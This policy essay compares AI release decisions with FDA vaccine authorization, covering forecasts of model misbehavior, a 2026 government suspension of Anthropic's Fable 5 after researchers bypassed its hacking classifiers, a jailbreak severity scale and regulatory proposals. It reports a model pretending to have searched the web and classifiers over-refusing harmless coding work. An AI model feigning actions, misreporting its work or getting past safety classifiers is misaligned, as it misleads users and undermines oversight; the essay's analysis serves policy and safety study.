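The FDA did not prove that COVID-19 vaccines were free of rare dangers before authorizing them. It authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on February 27, 2021. By April 13, six recipients had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts, and US health agencies recommended a pause that lasted ten days (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*).

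*Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 confirmed cases of the clotting syndrome and 9 deaths by June 2022 among more than 17 million US recipients of a first dose, or about 3.5 cases per million. AstraZeneca's vaccine had a higher reported rate in Britain, 14.9 per million first doses, according to *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, also emerged as a rare side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines only after their rollout.

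No practical trial would have found the clots. At 3.5 cases per million, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people, about as many as in Moderna's trial, would have had roughly a 5% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance would have required about 850,000 vaccinated people, and a single case would not have shown that the vaccine caused the clots.

The FDA expected this. Fink told its advisers in October 2020 that some side effects would be too uncommon for even large trials to detect, and that others might take longer to appear or affect groups with little trial data, such as pregnant women. Besides the minimum follow-up during the trial, the agency wanted every EUA request to include a plan for actively tracking deaths, hospitalizations and other serious problems among vaccinated people. A national reporting system also collected reports of suspected side effects from any vaccine. Officials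 identified the clotting cases through this system. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* concludes that the evidence supports a causal link.

So the FDA accepted some uncertainty about rare harms. A trial that met only the 3,000-person minimum could have missed a side effect that would affect 17,000 of 17 million recipients. The agency could accept this risk because it had measured a large benefit and could stop the rollout.

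AI developers could treat many failures the same way, by setting a limit before release and watching for rarer problems afterward. In some respects they are better placed than the FDA, since they can monitor conversations directly and withdraw a model from their own servers within minutes. But this approach depends on the first few cases being survivable. Six cases of clotting were enough to prompt a pause, but developers might not learn that a model can help start a pandemic until it has done so. They also can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded.

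### Where a number would work now

The objection is therefore right about some AI questions and wrong about others.

| Question | Could it take a numerical bar now? |
|---|---|
| How often does the model misbehave in ordinary use? | Yes, with a margin for error |
| How likely is the next session to reveal a new kind of failure? | Yes, if the test tasks resemble real ones |
| How much does the model help novices with a set task? | Yes, at considerable cost |
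| Has the model shown a dangerous ability? | Yes, as a trigger for safeguards |
| Does the model lack a dangerous ability? | No |
| Could the model cause an unprecedented catastrophe? | No |

The OpenAI study shows how a bar for ordinary misbehavior might work. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 and recorded the forecasts before looking at real use. Across three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. If the bar had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed on the forecast and then exceeded the bar more than threefold in real use.

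The forecasts also did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better at predicting large changes. They can't cover very rare events either. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for failures that nobody has thought of. A developer chooses a tolerable chance, such as 1%, that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. It tests the system on realistic tasks and records each failure that differs from the earlier ones. After every session, it recalculates an upper limit on that chance, and it can stop testing once the limit falls below the level it chose. The developer can check as often as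 it likes, because the method uses the same kind of betting mathematics as the e-value.

This could almost be used as a numerical standard as it is, but it depends on testers being able to recognize a failure and decide whether it is new. It also counts every kind of failure equally, so a system could meet the 1% limit and still fail disastrously once in a million sessions.

The FDA wanted the bottom of the confidence interval for the benefit to be high enough, and an AI standard for studies of novices could require the top of the interval for the harm to be low enough. Suppose the limit is a 10-point increase in the novices' success rate, and 20% succeed both with and without the model. With 290 people in each group, the top of the 95% interval would be about 6.5 points, and the model would pass. With 80 in each group, it would be about 12.4 points, and the model would fail, even though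 the measured increase was zero in both studies. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for larger studies. A passing result would hold only for the tasks and tools tested, but it would rule out a stated amount of harm with a stated level of confidence.

For most other dangerous abilities, a low test score doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks the ability. A high score on a hacking test, however, is good evidence that a model can hack, so a developer can commit to adding safeguards at that score, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

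No test score can yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or would never turn against its developers. A standard could still specify how thoroughly testers must look before they report finding nothing. For example, it could require them to train the model on the task first and to show that the same test detects the dangerous ability in a reference model that has it. A developer that met these requirements might still be wrong about its model, but it could no longer use a weak test to clear it.

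## What happened when the US government judged AI models without a published bar?

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a review process for AI models that create security risks. He wanted companies to release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

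This would be a higher bar than the FDA set for vaccines, since the FDA accepted some uncertainty about rare harms. No AI developer could yet meet it. But Hassett also promised "a clear roadmap to everybody", which is closer to what the FDA gave vaccine makers in June 2020. Over the next two months, the government restricted two companies' models, and it never published the roadmap.

### An order that ruled out licensing

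The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers exploit. Anthropic had shared it with a limited group in April and warned that a wider release would be too risky. In late May, the White House seemed ready to sign an order on such models and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

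In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The testing process would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the voluntary framework, a company could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. The order also rules out any mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

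The order's capability threshold determines which models the government would like to examine, but not what an examination must find before a company can release one. The order doesn't call for a standard for what evidence is enough, even a classified one. This fits a voluntary scheme, in which, on paper, no model could fail. The testing also covers only hacking, so it would not check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

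### Three days on the market

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

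Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. But the agencies had until August 1 to write the framework, so the test case came before the framework was due.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of the findings and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, but the company resisted. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. No foreign national could use either model without a license, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'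 nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, was of a kind the Commerce Department already used to tell a single company that it needs an export license. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly over sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It is less clear that they can apply to a chatbot, since the law hasn't settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, according to Harvard Law Review.

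### The government's case

Officials have mostly explained the decision anonymously, and their accounts fairly consistently describe the bypass as serious. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that was partly relaying Politico's reporting. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, pointed out that Anthropic itself had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation. He therefore considered the company responsible for fixing a hole in the safeguards, according to a summary by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site.

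Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the export controls, and that Anthropic hadn't taken requests for a fix seriously enough given what the two sides had discussed before the launch. The official who spoke to Politico called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, but said the law didn't require them to.

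There is a good argument for acting quickly if officials believed that anyone could now get past the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool. Waiting several weeks for a full evaluation might have allowed serious harm, and they could lift a mistaken suspension but couldn't undo a wave of cyberattacks. The evidence for their belief is harder to assess, because they published none of it. It is also unclear from Kessler's answer whether CAISI had examined this bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

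### Anthropic's case

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials asked the company to withdraw the model within 90 minutes but gave no details in the first call.

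Anthropic's main evidence came later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had blocked as an extra precaution.

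| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the bypass work?** | Yes | Yes |
| **What did it expose?** | The full hacking abilities of the stronger model | Routine work that weaker models can also do |
| **How did Anthropic respond on June 12?** | It brushed off the concerns | It replied within minutes and never refused to fix a problem |
| **What evidence is public?** | Officials' statements | The names of the models it compared |

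So the NSA's verification doesn't settle much, because nobody disputes that the bypass worked. The dispute is over how much it exposed.

Anthropic's comparison is decent evidence that the results in Amazon's report were harmless. The company had an interest in the outcome and ran the tests itself, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the tests. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have done. If the vulnerabilities were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, tests on them couldn't show whether Fable 5 would also have helped with much harder ones. To find out, testers would have to try the bypass on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

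The company had a stronger objection to the standard itself. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behavior, so withdrawing a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February after testers found six universal jailbreaks. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard, but nobody had decided how much stricter that standard should be.

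Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the suspension. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and allowed Mythos 5 to return to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, since it could check a list of 100 organizations but not millions of users.

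*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Paubox, an email security company, quotes Lutnick as writing that his department and Anthropic had worked closely to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the president had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier.

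Two things had visibly changed. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that applies to the old safeguards too, it's hard to see why the suspension was necessary. CAISI might have explained this in its own report, but it had reportedly been told to stop publishing them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies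 carried out the order. The public therefore heard CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 from Anthropic.

### What the 99% figure measures

The figure measures how often the new classifier stops attempts that use one known technique. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon reported, which was presumably what the government had asked for, but it provides very little evidence about whether Fable 5 was safe to release.

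The main gap is how the classifier would do against other techniques. Anthropic built it to recognize this bypass, so its success here doesn't predict how it would do against one that nobody has found yet. As Tom's Hardware points out, the model can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The classifier only detects the request and sends it to the older model. A more informative test would have given the new safeguards to attackers who had not seen them and counted how often they got through.

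Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts the figure is based on, so readers can't calculate its margin of error. The failures may not matter much, since Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Finally, the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, so a filter that blocked every request would score 100%. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one, but it doesn't say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5's filters were too broad. A regulator that judged a safeguard only by how much it blocks would ignore false refusals.

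### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers have no common way to decide how urgent a new jailbreak is, and that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Anthropic published after Fable 5's return uses four scores to rate each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

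| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| **Ease of weaponization:** how much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
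| **Discoverability:** how easily can attackers get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible rule for a company grading its own product, because the company can't use its discretion to make the result look better.

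However, the scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0. The officials said the jailbreak exposed the full abilities of the best hacking model in the world, which would make the capability gain as high as it could be. But both sides would at least have known which question to test. The scale also doesn't give governments the standard that Anthropic said they lacked, because Anthropic offers it as a way to describe risks consistently, not as a rule for when to withdraw a model.

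Scoring a jailbreak against existing tools also means that its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been rated severe, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. That is reasonable for one old vulnerability. But if all models get better at hacking at the same time, the scores will fall even though the danger hasn't. Safeguards that depend on rivals' releases have the same weakness.

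### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners while the administration built its system for testing models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that access began with 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving customers individually.

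OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary when it launched the limited preview on June 26. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI could probably have refused, but the government had just shut down a competitor's model after the competitor resisted a similar request.

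CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The government then agreed to a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model on July 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Altman had good reason to flatter the people who had just cleared his product, but his account suggests that the review affected the model and didn't just delay it. Other developers could have learned from the changes if they had known what OpenAI changed and which test results prompted it.

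### Worse than an "FDA for AI"?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval of AI models, but its paper *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government had created something possibly worse. After both models had returned, Londoño wrote that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits set by Congress. A formal system for AI would also require the government to publish its reasoning and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

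Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Kessler's testimony partly supports him, because a review is not really voluntary if a company can expect export controls for declining it. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the June order.

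Londoño is right on his main point, that OpenAI and Anthropic could not have designed their safeguards to meet a government standard they had no way to know. But some of his criticism goes too far. He writes that Anthropic had claimed to have the government's assurance that Fable 5 was safe, but the company's statement mentions only joint testing. He also says there was no report of an expert-led evaluation before the controls, whereas the White House says the NSA had checked Amazon's findings. He may also be too generous to the FDA, whose loose authorizations of COVID-19 treatments in 2020 show that an established agency can also judge badly when its standard is vague.

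### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The June order classified the testing process and the threshold, but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

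Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. That should make the results more relevant, but a company will have spent most of its money on the model before it learns of any objection.

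The framework oddly excludes open models, which anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw an open model after release, so early review matters more for open models than for Fable 5. The exclusion would do less harm if open models stayed well behind the best closed ones.

Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at an August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. The government has a fair reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them. But it could still publish how it weighs a jailbreak, much as xAI once published a pass mark without the test questions.

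The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who received copies, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had still not published any criteria for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

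## Who could set and judge a bar for AI?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. Under all four, the developer still writes its own capability thresholds and decides before release whether a model has crossed them. Governments mainly take over enforcement, although the EU also gives an outside body some of the judging.

### What the laws leave to developers

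The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ mathematical operations. Developers of such models must test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. But this threshold only determines who has these duties, and a model far above it can still go on sale.

The July 2025 code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to setting a bar for release. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must divide each severe risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. They must also leave a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code nearly requires a sufficiency criterion, but the developer writes the criterion. xAI signed this part of the code in 2025 and still removed the numerical limits from its framework in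 June 2026, so developers seem to have wide latitude in interpreting "measurable".

The European Commission is a kind of external arbiter, because it can disagree with the developer afterward. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to test a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main difference from the FDA is timing, because a vaccine maker needed the FDA's permission before it could sell anything.

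California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how likely such an outcome has to be or what evidence would show that a model is safe enough. If a company breaks its own published framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

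In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic design, which lets companies choose their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and has the government check their claims. Because AI changes so quickly, they argue, legislators risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

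The worry about fixing a poor measure in law is justified, as the EU's computing-power threshold shows. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Three years after a model is trained with exactly the threshold amount, a developer could match it with about a sixth of that computing power at the slow end of Epoch AI's estimates, or less than 1% at the fast end. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which is a partial remedy.

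A weakness of "trust but verify" is that the government can only verify claims that are precise enough to be shown false. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the same sentence of OpenAI's framework in opposite ways. A California developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the state thinks a framework is too weak, the law doesn't let it impose a stronger one.

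New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that ban even to a developer that had followed its own framework, although the ban didn't set a threshold for sufficient evidence either. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

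New York is also starting a center at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The center would give the state some expertise of its own, which it would need before setting a bar.

Illinois has a similar law, Senate Bill 315, which also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

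| | Who writes the capability thresholds? | Who decides before release? | Who checks or acts later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Developer | Developer | European Commission, which can restrict a model or fine its developer |
| **California** | Developer | Developer | Attorney general, who can seek fines |
| **New York** | Developer | Developer | The state, which can seek fines |
| **Illinois** | Developer | Developer | The state, and an independent auditor from 2028 |

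### What experts wanted instead

Experts had already rejected letting companies alone set the thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 379 people for their views in September and October 2024, and 166 responded. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

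| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement had the lowest score of all 98. Experts didn't want governments to do the job alone either. The most popular choice was a panel of different stakeholders, but none of the four laws uses such a panel to set capability thresholds.

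The survey shows that few of these experts trust companies to set their own limits, but it is weaker evidence about who should set them instead. The respondents were not a random sample, and many advise governments on AI, so they may be inclined to favor a public role. Schuett and colleagues also note that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

Private-sector respondents were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold, rating the idea 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. But the reported averages fit groups of only 12 and 33 people, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.35 points.

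Experts were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical. About 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement. Yet they strongly supported outside verification, which is hard to do if nobody can measure whether a company has met a threshold. Numerical thresholds have problems too. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 25 of 45 participants called computing power an imperfect guide to risk, and 14 said that limits based on it go out of date quickly.

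### Bills that take over one job at a time

Members of Congress have proposed taking various tasks away from developers, and a 2025 U.S. Senate bill focuses on testing. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program that offers classified tests, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. The program would collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an incident. Applying a numerical limit would require this kind of data, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

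The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about enforcement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If such a law had been in force in June, officials would not have needed export controls to take Fable 5 offline, but they would still have had to decide how much danger justified doing so.

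A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, an obligation to take reasonable precautions. Courts often decide what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, so a developer learns less in advance from a duty of care than from a required test result.

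Some advocates want the government to set the bar as well. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media sent senators a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states stay free to add stricter rules. The letter doesn't propose a standard. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that the senator called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing in October.

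One danger is that a president could use these powers for political ends. Londoño predicts that a federal agency able to approve or refuse models would punish companies the administration dislikes. He finds this especially worrying for AI because AI produces speech. There is already some reason for concern about CAISI's independence. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

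This objection is strongest when a power comes without a criterion for using it. In 2020, the FDA kept its two-month follow-up rule for vaccines despite White House pressure, but it had no such rule to help it resist pressure over the treatments. A published criterion wouldn't stop an official from misusing the power to block a model, but it would make misuse much easier to see.

### Approval before release

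Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped create modern AI, wants AI developers to need a regulator's approval before release (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). On a podcast in October 2026, he compared AI to drugs. According to IT之家, he said that a company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI needs at least a similar requirement.

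The billion-dollar cost matters because expensive tests discourage companies from submitting products they know are unsafe, as happens with drugs. If a developer knew its model was unsafe but could earn $10 billion by releasing it, a billion-dollar test would be worth attempting only if the chance of passing by luck was above 10%. But the money has to pay for informative tests. A regulator that only made the process expensive would keep out small developers without learning much about large ones.

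Hinton wants developers to prove that their products are safe, but no test can yet show this for the worst dangers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell looked at this problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and get a license that depends at least partly on the results. They give several reasons it might fit AI badly: the harms are deeply uncertain and may spread from one place to another, many different parties help to build and use a model, and the product is hard to define.

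The FDA approves a drug at a particular dose for a particular use. But an AI developer can give a model new tools the week after its release, and better tools can make the same model far more capable. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its tools and decide which changes require a new application.

*Certified Safe* (2024) offers a detailed design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a large amount of computing power, and it has four stages:

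1. Before training, the developer gets permission to start. It submits a timeline and estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and agrees to security measures.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
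4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets out where and how the developer can deploy it, and what safety measures must continue afterward.

This order is sensible because the regulator writes the requirements before anyone has the final results. It also reduces delay, since much of the work happens while the model is still in training. And because the regulator writes a new list for each model, an outdated benchmark needn't stay in force for years. But a developer could bargain for easier requirements than its competitors got. Publishing the parts of each list that wouldn't assist an attacker would help prevent this.

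*Certified Safe* has a clear place for a sufficiency criterion but doesn't yet supply the requirements. The five main challenges it identifies include writing a specific and complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test each one. It urges policymakers to start on the list early.

It also cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, as a reason for optimism. That record is impressive, but aviation regulators learned a great deal from earlier crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. An AI regulator would have to get the most important requirements right with much less practice.

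The history of drug regulation provides a better argument for outside approval. In 1937, the company Massengill sold a medicine whose toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Its own laboratory had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance before the sale, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous until doctors reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. The company may have been honest about its results, but it had chosen the wrong tests.

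The law that followed gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. A time limit protects companies from endless delay, but if a product can go on sale when the time runs out, a slow regulator approves it by default. A 180-day review is also long for AI, because a developer that finished a major model every three months would have two newer ones waiting when the first review ended. A regulator could limit the problem by reserving full reviews for models much more capable than any it has already approved.

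The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which Hamza Chaudhry wrote in December 2026 for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would also require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a system. This should help with the first challenge *Certified Safe* lists, that a company might skip the approval process and use the model internally.

The act would also ban the most dangerous systems outright, but the institute's summary doesn't explain what result would put a system in that group. The wording matters because today's tests could support a ban on models that demonstrate a certain ability, but not a rule that developers must prove their models lack it.

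### Auditors need something to audit against

An audit requirement takes some of the judging away from the developer without requiring anyone to get permission. Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

One pitfall is that audits vary enormously in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

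| Level | What it involves | When? |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3 and AAL-4** | Auditors take much less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

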